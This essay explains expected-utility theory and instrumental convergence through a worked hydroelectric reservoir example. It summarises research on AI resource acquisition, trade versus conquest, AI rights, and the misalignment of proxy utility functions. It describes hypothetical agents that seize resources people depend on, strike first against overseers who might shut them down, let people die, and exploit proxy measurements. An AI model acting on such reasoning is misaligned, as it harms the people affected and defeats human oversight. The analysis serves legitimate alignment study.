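# How an agent's utility function shapes its plans, including plans for outcomes that humans reject

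## Preferences, utility functions and plans

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. The term comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires affect choice. In decision theory, an agent is anything that can weigh courses of action and take one, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use utility functions to reason about what a capable machine would do before anyone builds it. Much of their worry concerns cases where people would reject the plan that scores highest on the machine's utility function.

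In an invented example, a computer program runs a hydroelectric reservoir for one year and must choose between two plans. Plan A keeps the water at its usual level, which yields 100 units of energy and leaves a wetland at the head of the valley unchanged. Plan B drains the wetland into the reservoir and yields 130 units. The people who live in the valley fully understand plan B and reject it. The program's utility function measures only the energy produced that year.

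In decision theory, an outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in every respect that matters to anyone's preferences. The outcome here includes the drained wetland and the unhappy residents as well as the 130 units of energy, even though the program's utility function depends only on the energy. An agent prefers one outcome to another when it ranks the first as more desirable, and is indifferent between them when it ranks them equally. For a given amount of energy, the program's utility is the same whether or not the wetland is drained, so the program is indifferent to the wetland, but the residents are not. Plan B leads to a rejected outcome, meaning one that the people affected or in charge would refuse if they understood it and were asked.

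### From a ranking to numbers

If an agent can compare every pair of outcomes in a finite set, and its comparisons never run in a circle, we can number the outcomes in order from worst to best. These numbers record only the order, which is not enough information for choosing under uncertainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows that changing an agent's utilities can change its best choice even when its ranking of outcomes stays the same. In the example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose a dry walk without the umbrella has a utility of 10, a dry walk with it 5, and a soaking 0. Taking the umbrella then gives a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and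 2, taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

The distances between outcomes on the utility scale must therefore be meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring them with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a person choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The person is offered a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the gamble is exactly as attractive as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

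This procedure assumes that the person values a gamble at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 what it takes for the assumption to hold. They put four conditions on an agent's preferences over gambles:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
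- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent faces, on both sides, the same added chance of some third thing C.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if it ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function over outcomes. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. If we subtract 100 from every score in the reservoir program's utility function and divide the results by 30, plan A scores 0 and plan B scores 1, but the program makes the same choices.

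Each condition has critics. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate independence. They prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first choice gives the second, so independence requires the two preferences to match. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility, yet many decision theorists hesitate to call people who choose this way irrational. Completeness is also doubtful when outcomes differ enough in kind. It is hard, for example, to compare two more people being literate with two more people living to sixty.

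The theorem leaves open what the agent wants, which matters more for what a machine would do. The four conditions concern only how preferences relate to one another. A program can meet them if it ranks outcomes by energy alone, by the health of the wetland, or by the number of ducks facing north. A utility function doesn't have to be selfish either, since somebody who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners also has one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the same point about machines. The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility concerns how it pursues its goals, and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

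### The choice rule

The gambles in the theorem come with known odds, but anyone running a reservoir has to estimate the odds for rainfall, silt build-up and what the neighbours will do. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers such cases. If an agent's preferences meet Savage's conditions, they determine a set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function, which represents its desires.

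AI researchers usually call an agent's beliefs about which outcomes follow from which plans, and how probably, its world model. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes step by step how an agent would use one. The agent holds an internal representation of the world, including its own place in it. For every action open to it, the agent copies this representation, models itself performing the action in the copy, and assigns probabilities to what might follow. The utility function evaluates the outcomes that the world model describes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *Utility Engineering* when they apply these ideas to language models.

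A plan, or policy, specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet. "Drain the wetland" is short for something longer, with instructions for a wet spring, a dry summer and a broken pump. For each plan the agent computes

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome if the agent follows the plan) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The choice rule is then to take the plan with the highest expected utility. An agent that always follows this rule is an expected-utility maximiser, and if several plans tie for the top it may take any of them. The rule needs three inputs: the available plans, the world model and the utility function.

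In the reservoir example, each plan has one certain outcome, so its expected utility is simply the utility of that outcome. EU(A) is 100 and EU(B) is 130, so the program drains the wetland. It has no wish to harm the wetland, which is not part of the calculation. If plan A had yielded 131 units, the program would have left the wetland alone, again without regard for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* reproduces a question-and-answer session in which Stephen Hawking gave a similar example. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

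A change in the world model can reverse the decision without any change in the utility function. Suppose the program assigns probability q to the drained ground leaking, and a leak would reduce plan B's yield to 50 units. Then EU(B) = 130(1 − q) + 50q = 130 − 80q. At q = 0.2, EU(B) is 114 and the program still drains the wetland. Once q passes 0.375, plan A scores higher. An observer might conclude that the program had come to value the reeds, although only its estimate of the probability of a leak had changed.

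A real reservoir program would have far more than two available plans, and listing them takes more care than it seems to. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe much the same rule (calculate the expected utility of each action and take the best), then ask which actions are available. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to evolve an oscillating circuit. In simulation, the algorithm would have found an oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The system could do more than its designers had in mind, and a choice rule applies to everything the system can do.

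Soares and Fallenstein are mainly concerned with a difficulty in the world model. Using the formula requires working out what would happen if the agent followed a plan, often one it won't follow, and theorists disagree about how to do this. On the causal view, the agent should count only what its choice brings about, while on the evidential view it should count whatever its choice would be evidence for. The two views give different results mostly when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, as a machine's own programmers might. They give the same numbers when plans and background facts are independent, as with the rain and clay in the reservoir example.

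### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

The program values energy for its own sake, which makes energy its final goal. It does not value a drained wetland that way. Draining is an instrumental goal, something the program pursues only because it helps to bring about a final goal, and it would drop the idea the moment a better source of water turned up. The utility function ranks outcomes and so records final goals. Instrumental goals come out of the calculation, from the utility function and the world model together, which is why two agents with very different final goals can end up pursuing the same means. (The claim that this happens for most final goals in most situations is known as instrumental convergence.)

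In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with nearly any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a program's intelligence does not guarantee that it will want to keep the wetland.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to grasp moral truths, and that these would move it to act well. Bostrom replies that even if there are such truths, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. That seems right, but the reply depends on a definition of "intelligence" that leaves out moral insight. It shows that a highly intelligent agent that is indifferent to morality is possible, but gives little evidence about how likely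 one is. Bostrom also allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims that at least one such agent is possible, but makes no claim about every design or every way of building agents. Yudkowsky also sets out a stronger version there, in which the existence of an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. The weak version is enough for the reservoir example. Better forecasting would give the program more accurate figures for plans A and B, but it would not, on its own, add the wetland to the utility function.

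### How people's rejection can change the choice

So far, the residents' rejection of plan B has made no difference to the program's choice. Even if the program had read every letter of protest and predicted the public mood exactly, its calculation would still return 130 against 100. The rejection can change the choice only by changing one of these numbers, which can happen in two ways.

The residents' rejection can be a term in the utility function. If the designers subtract w units whenever the program drains the wetland over the residents' objections, plan B scores 130 − w, and the program chooses plan A if w exceeds 30. The rejection can also be a fact in the world model. Residents can block the sluice, go to court or have the program switched off, and if the program expects this to bring plan B's average yield below 100, it will choose plan A with its utility function unchanged. In that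 case the objection matters only through its effect on the energy produced. Rejection can also enter the world model as evidence. Perhaps the residents object because they have seen that ground leak before, and their letters raise q above 0.375.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) support this point formally in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. A fact has a "response incentive" if, under every optimal policy, changing the fact would change the decision in at least some circumstances. They prove that a diagram allows a response incentive exactly when a path of arrows still leads from the fact to the decision after certain observations are removed. These are the observations that tell the agent nothing about the utility its decision can affect, given the decision and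 everything else it observes.

Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their imagined group of students, grades depend on the quality of the high school and not on gender, so an optimal predictor has reason to use the school but not gender, even if gender is in the file. The residents' opinion is like gender in the original reservoir case, because the program may observe it but it carries no information about energy. Both remedies add the missing connection, either directly from opinion to utility or through what people do and know about the site.

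If plans A and B both yielded 115 units, an optimal program could break the tie in any way, including by a vote of the residents. Everitt and Carey's definition excludes such cases because it requires all the optimal policies to respond. People can also change the remaining input, the list of plans, by deleting plan B from the software before the program chooses. That would save the wetland, but the people would be the ones responding, and the program's ranking of A and B would stay the same.

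Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not settle whether real systems fit this picture. An agent may choose as if it were maximising expected utility even though it contains no utility function and calculates no averages. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that the same choices also fit other descriptions, in which the agent has incoherent beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation throughout his proofs, but he calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it.

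## How a final goal gives value to means and resources

The reservoir program's utility function assigns no value to pumps, steel or stored water in themselves. If the program spends energy on them, it does so because they will help produce energy later. An agent can work out what such things are worth by reasoning backward from outcomes to the present, one step at a time.

### Working backwards from the outcomes

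Suppose the program now runs the reservoir for three years, and its utility is the total energy produced over that time. The reservoir yields 100 units a year. At the start of any year, the program can build a second turbine, which reduces that year's output by 10 units and adds 8 units in each later year.

The calculation begins with year 3, the last. A program that already has the turbine gets 108 units that year. A program without it gets 100 if it does nothing and 90 if it builds one. It does nothing, because no later year remains to recover the 10 units lost by building. A turbine in place at the start of year 3 is therefore worth 8 units.

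At the start of year 2, a program with the turbine will get 108 + 108 = 216 units. A program without it will get 100 + 100 = 200 by doing nothing or 90 + 108 = 198 by building one, so it does nothing. Having the turbine at this point is therefore worth 216 − 200 = 16 units.

The program has no turbine at the start of year 1. Doing nothing yields 100 units and leaves the program in a position worth 200, for a total of 300. Building yields 90 units and leaves it in a position worth 216, for a total of 306, so the program builds. Building a turbine loses 10 units in the year it is built and gains 8 in each later year, so it raises the total only when at least two more years follow.

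The Bellman equation describes this procedure for any number of steps. It takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Here t is the year and s is the state at the start of it, which in this example means whether the turbine is standing. V_t(s) is the value of being in that state, and a is an action the agent could take. The term r(s, a) is the utility gained during the year. Each s′ is a state that might follow, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent's world model gives it, and V_{t+1}(s′) is the value of starting the next year there. The sum runs over all the states that might follow, and "max" selects the action with the highest total. After the last year, V is 0. (Many versions also multiply later values by a discount factor. Without one, a unit of energy counts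 the same in any year.)

So far every probability has been 1. If the program instead assigns a 0.6 probability to a new turbine working, building in year 1 is worth 90 + 0.6 × 216 + 0.4 × 200 = 299.6. Not building is worth 300, so the program doesn't build.

In the equation, the value of a means also depends on what the agent could do without it. A turbine already working at the start of year 1 would add 24 units over the three years, but it would be worth only 18 to the program. The program would get 324 units with that turbine and could still get 306 without it by building its own.

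Things that help an agent obtain a means get their value in the same way. If the program lacked only a steel shaft for the turbine, it would trade up to 6 units of energy for the shaft, the difference between 306 and 300. A truck that could fetch the shaft would get its value from the shaft. Steel, land, energy and computing power are useful in many plans, so an agent can have reason to gather them before it knows which plan it will follow.

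### Why no separate drive is needed

The program can acquire steel year after year without its designers having given it a desire for steel, because it expects the steel to help it achieve its final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a deliberately bad argument about plane tickets. The argument is that nobody gets on an airplane without a ticket, so passengers must enjoy buying tickets and will probably buy another if offered one. It fails because passengers buy tickets to get somewhere, and they don't need a separate drive to buy tickets.

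A separate drive would make the program worse at producing energy. Suppose the designers add 5 points to its utility for owning a second turbine at the end. If only one year remains after this one, building now scores −10 + 8 + 5 = 3, so the program builds the turbine and ends up with 2 units less energy than if it had done nothing. Arbital makes the same point about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it also valued metal for its own sake, it might keep the metal instead of turning it into paperclips.

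Some agents do have separate drives. Natural selection gave people curiosity, so they often want to find things out even when they have no use for the knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because our ancestors repeated whatever had been rewarded for a long time before they evolved the ability to plan ahead. He allows that some ways of developing AI might have a similar result. A machine might therefore gather resources because it has worked out that they are useful, or because it wants them for their own sake. These two kinds of machine would behave differently once the resources stopped being useful.

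Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with chess. A strong chess program will give up a pawn if that improves its chance of checkmate, even though it usually defends its pawns and an observer might conclude that it has a drive to protect them. The reservoir program would treat its turbine the same way. At the start of year 2, it would refuse to trade the turbine for 12 units of energy, because the turbine would still produce 16 extra units. A year later it would accept the same trade, because the turbine would then produce only 8 extra units.

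An agent's final goal also limits what it will destroy to get raw materials. A paperclip maximiser would not tear apart a working paperclip factory for its metal, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

An agent can miss a useful means if it doesn't look far enough ahead. If the reservoir program considers only this year and the next, it compares 198 units with a turbine to 200 without one and rejects the turbine, which would have produced 6 more units over three years. Real planners have to limit their search, since an agent with ten options a year has a thousand possible sequences over three years and ten billion over ten.

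Errors in the world model have similar effects. The program that gives a new turbine a 0.6 chance of working will reject it even if it would have worked. If the program wrongly assigns a probability of 1 to a defective turbine working, it will build the turbine and finish with 290 units instead of 300. A means gets its value from what the agent expects it to do, so an agent can work hard to obtain something useless.

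An agent that doesn't reason ahead may still come to seek resources. If its programmers add computing power and it then performs better, training may reinforce the behaviour that preceded the addition. Arbital suggests that a system could learn to repeat such behaviour without understanding that it is a program running on computers.

An agent can also reject a means that is better than doing nothing, because another means is better still. In Yudkowsky's example, a traveller could get to San Francisco by buying a plane ticket from him for $20,000, but someone else sells one for $400. In the reservoir example, suppose the program has a crew for only one job in year 1, and dredging the reservoir would cost 2 units then and add 7 in each later year. Over the three years, dredging gains 12 units and the turbine gains 6, so the program dredges the reservoir and doesn't build the turbine.

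The more narrowly we describe a means, the more likely it is that something else will work better. An agent has many alternatives to mining resources with pickaxes, but few to acquiring resources at all. Yudkowsky says an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. He thinks paperclips, diamonds and a flourishing civilisation all meet this condition as goals, because more energy would allow a little more of each. An agent with a limited task and a penalty for side effects would not meet it.

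### A model of an agent that takes resources

The turbine stands on the program's own site, and people care what happens to the wetland outside it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) presents a mathematical model of when an agent will take resources from a place whose condition doesn't matter to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built the model to test the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to amass resources.

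The model's universe consists of n regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent divides a stock of resources among the regions, and the resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources, produce them or simply require them. The definition also covers technology, in the form of machines that turn one resource into another.

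The agent's utility is a sum over the regions in their final states:

U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

Here s_i is the final state of region i, and U_i(s_i) is the utility the agent assigns to that state. The agent is indifferent to what state region i ends up in if U_i is the same for every possible state. It chooses whichever feasible plan gives the highest total utility.

Two further definitions let us say when the agent takes resources. A null action produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that includes at least one non-null action and may need resources to start, but causes no lasting loss of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because every step must return all the resources committed to it. A cheap lunch that needs no resources is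 a "free lunch".

Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in region i, and one of its best plans takes nothing from there. If region i offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves idle, the agent can add the lunch to the plan without losing anything, because the other regions still get all the resources they had before and changes in region i don't affect the agent's utility. So at least one of the best plans takes resources from region i. If the lunch is free, this is true whatever the agent wants in the other regions.

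That result still allows the agent to choose another of its best plans, one that leaves region i alone. Under a further condition, the agent must take resources from the region. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs to get more than u from the other regions, then every best plan takes resources from region i. A plan that takes nothing from region i gets at most u from the other regions, and it can't make up the difference in region i because the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

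The original reservoir example fits this pattern, with the dam as one region and the wetland as another. u is 100, and the wetland's water raises the yield to 130, so every best plan takes the water.

The paper acknowledges that its mathematics is easy, and much depends on the assumption that a "cheap lunch" exists. The theorem also proves only that the agent takes something. Cutting a few reeds for fuel would count as a non-null action, and the residents might not mind. To conclude that the agent would do serious harm, we also need to know how much it can gain by taking more.

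### Why valuing the human region may not protect it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that making the agent care slightly about the region where people live isn't enough to stop it from taking that region's resources. Let Δu_i be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region i. If the resources from that region would allow the agent to get more than u + Δu_i elsewhere, every best plan still takes them. If the reservoir program valued an intact wetland at 20 units more than a drained one, it would still drain it, because the threshold is 30, the same as for the penalty on overriding the residents' objections.

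An agent that cares a lot about a region can also fail to protect it if the agent values the wrong things there. A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates this. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the cell into a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the total number of 1s, weighted by region.

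Suppose people live in a region with the pattern 0110 and want to keep it that way, while the only other region contains 0000. If the agent is indifferent to the people's region and gives the other a weight of 1, it burns all four cells in the people's region and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111, for a score of 4. If it left the people's region alone, it would have to burn two cells in the other region to change the remaining two, and would score only 2.

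If the agent now gives both regions a weight of 1, its best score is 5, which it reaches by burning three of the six 0s and changing the other three into 1s. The two 1s in the people's region survive, but both of its 0s are burned or changed, so every best plan destroys the pattern 0110. If the agent gives the people's region a weight of 2, it turns the whole region into 1111, so the people still don't get what they want even though the agent cares about their region more than any other.

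Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. If the agent gives the region any positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns or changes all the others. They conclude that people's preferences are unlikely to survive the agent's choices. This conclusion also assumes that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, an assumption they take from Bostrom and Yudkowsky without proving it. If the people in the Bit Universe had happened to want 1111, an agent that cared about their region would have served them well.

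### What the model assumes

Regions in the model affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources, but real places also affect each other directly. If the wetland filters silt out of the river, draining the wetland may clog the turbines. Suppose the silt would reduce the yield after draining from 130 units to 90. The program would then keep the wetland, even though its utility function doesn't mention it, but only until it found a way to filter the silt with fewer resources.

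The agent also knows what each of its plans will lead to. The paper says that this comes close to assuming omniscience, and that no practical algorithm could maximise expected utility exactly in a realistic environment. It still predicts that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates a maximiser would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. The model doesn't show how capable a system must be before it behaves this way, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular machine would.

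The model includes rival agents only as part of the regions, and only to the extent that the agent can predict what they will do. Nobody in the model makes the agent an offer or plans against it. The agent is outside all the regions, so the model has no natural way to represent a threat to shut it down. These gaps matter most for the argument about trade, because trade and conflict depend on how others respond.

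### Whether trade would protect people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss several writers who thought that powerful machines would have good reasons to treat people well. J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal.

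They reply that an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. They consider Waser's view reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If the machine could rearrange the places where people live and nobody could stop it, it would trade only if it gained more from trading than from the rearrangement.

Suppose the residents of the valley own solar panels that produce 35 units of energy a year, and they offer to let the program run them if it leaves the wetland alone. The program would get 100 + 35 = 135 units, which is more than the 130 it gets from draining, so it accepts. But suppose it could also seize the panels, using c units of energy to do so. Draining the wetland and taking the panels would then yield 165 − c, so the same offer protects the wetland only if c is more than 30.

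Arbital makes a similar objection to treating respect for property as a strategy that suits most goals. A paperclip maximiser might make more paperclips by trading with people than by doing nothing, and more still by turning the material in their bodies into machinery. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists keeping the local organisms alive to trade with them among the strategies that are not plausibly useful for most goals. The list assumes a very capable agent, and would be less convincing for one that still needed people to supply its electricity.

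Hall's argument appeals to comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous. According to this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both countries get the same food as before, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

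Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but points out that it takes both countries' existence for granted. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with the Sylvanians than by taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work did not always pay for their hay. He also mentions the European settlement of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than trade with the people living on it. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with his negative claims about Ricardo's principle, but says they don't make clear what the principle does apply to.

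### Whether abundance would protect people

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can use Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, so Tipler would have to show that Earth's are not worth collecting. They argue that this is hard to believe, since a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds an average of about 100 million joules of chemical energy.

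Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, that has surrounded the Sun with collectors. If it left a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

The reply refutes the claim that abundance alone would protect people. But by the same figures, an agent would gain only a few parts in ten billion by taking Earth's light, so a slight preference for keeping Earth as it is could outweigh the gain. As the Bit Universe shows, the preference would have to be for something close to what people want, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to give a superintelligence such a preference. His argument also depends on at least one such machine always benefiting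 from more energy. An agent whose utility function stopped rising at some point might have no use for the last of the sunlight.

### Making trade worth more than conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed recent case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that the law could give AI systems a reason to keep trading with people. Under present law, they say, an AI system whose goals its owners don't share can expect them to switch it off or reprogram it, so it has a reason to attack first, and so do the people who fear it.

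They represent this as a game. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

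Courts could enforce small contracts, however. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system might then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each exchange earns each side 3 points, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

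This calculation counts victory as a one-time gain but trade as a gain in every round. An agent that valued captured power stations by working backwards from its final goal would count their output in every later year. If the captured property produced 2 points per round in addition to the initial 5,000, trade would need more than 5,000 rounds to overtake conquest, and if it produced 3 or more, trade would never overtake it. The calculation also leaves out discounting, and a steep enough discount would keep the total from trade below 5,000 however long it lasted. According to the paper, cooperation also requires a game with no known final round, since both sides would otherwise expect an attack in that round and have reason to strike before it.

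The argument also depends on people having something to offer once machines are better at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any person, but controlling the repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. It might do better to hire people for the repairs and pay them in vaccine formulas. The trade works because computer chips are the scarce resource and people don't need advanced chips to live.

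The paper concedes that if energy were scarce instead, human workers would use up the energy the system most needed, and it would do better to seize the power supply and let people die. The reservoir program is close to this case, because the turbines and the wetland compete for the same water.

Conflict can destroy resources, which makes peace more attractive. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the machine's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from fighting and people could expect 4%. Both sides could still gain from peace, but people might have to accept very little.

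Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence about human societies. They cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite, and research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This is reasonable evidence about groups that can seriously hurt each other, but it is little evidence about an agent that could win while losing almost nothing. They agree that their proposal would fail against such an agent, but think a machine would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Yudkowsky is concerned with machines that have already passed it.

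Even for less powerful machines, the proposed rights would not rule out war. Once trade is worth more than conquest, each side does best by cooperating if it expects cooperation, but it still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. The authors hope that legal rights would help here too, by giving AI systems evidence that people intend to keep trading.

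## Why the highest-scoring outcome can be one that humans reject

Whether trade or abundance protects people matters most when an agent ranks outcomes differently from how they do. The agent's utility function may omit something people value, assign the wrong value to some outcomes, or assign high value to outcomes people reject.

The reservoir program's utility function omits the wetland. Suppose its designers notice this and add 40 points for a healthy wetland, which the program measures by how green the ground looks in satellite pictures. If a drained wetland sown with grass looks just as green, the new utility function scores it as healthy, so the program can drain the wetland and keep the 40 points. Suppose instead that the owners want to sell the valley floor as building land and add 20 points for dry ground. That utility function favours the outcome the residents reject.

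All three programs drain the wetland, but different changes would stop them. The original program would leave the wetland alone if it had a plan that yielded more than 130 units without draining it. The second program would leave it alone if its pictures showed the difference between reeds and grass, because draining would then score 130 and leaving the wetland alone would score 140. The third program gives draining 150 points, and it would drain the wetland even if that produced no extra energy.

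A utility function may describe exactly what the program's owners want, even when other people reject the outcome. The dispute is then about whose preferences the program should serve, and better measurement won't settle it. Designers are unlikely to favour an outcome they reject, so when a program surprises its own designers, omission and misjudgement are more likely causes.

### Leaving out something people value

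Suppose a program divides 12 units of water among irrigation, electricity and a wetland. People's true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit for one use adds less than the one before. An even split gives √4 + √4 + √4 = 6, the highest total possible.

The program has a proxy utility function, which captures only part of what its designers value. The proxy adds the square roots of the amounts of water given to irrigation and electricity and leaves out the wetland. The program therefore gives 6 units each to irrigation and electricity and none to the wetland. Compared with the even split, the proxy rises from 4 to 4.90 and true utility falls from 6 to 4.90.

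If the wetland has all the water at the start, the program does a lot of good before it does any harm:

| Irrigation | Electricity | Wetland | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Anyone who watched only the first few steps would conclude that the proxy worked well. Most of the damage comes at the end, when the program takes the wetland's last unit of water to raise its proxy score by 0.21.

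*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general version of this problem. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. A robot receives a proxy utility function that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, to maximise the proxy.

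They first prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can raise its proxy score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one. For the same reason, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent takes resources from regions whose condition it is indifferent to.

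"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that ranks posts for a website's users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these attributes can total at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a true utility of 20. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the utility function that the system maximises, because these are easier to measure. Maximising the proxy gives those two about 7.07 each and the others nothing, for a true utility of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first as the system optimises the proxy, then levels off and falls quickly.

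An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. If people's true utility were simply the total amount of water, every division of the 12 units would score 12, and they would lose nothing when the wetland dried out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when the harm has no limit. Let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state s is within the resource limit, and let U(s) be the person's true utility in that state. The condition is that, for every number u, the set

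{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction arrives at a state that is either impossible or bad.

If the condition holds, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any given level u or below, however low u is. This applies to every incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the result is not guaranteed, because for some incomplete proxy the robot can keep optimising while true utility repeatedly returns to an acceptable level.

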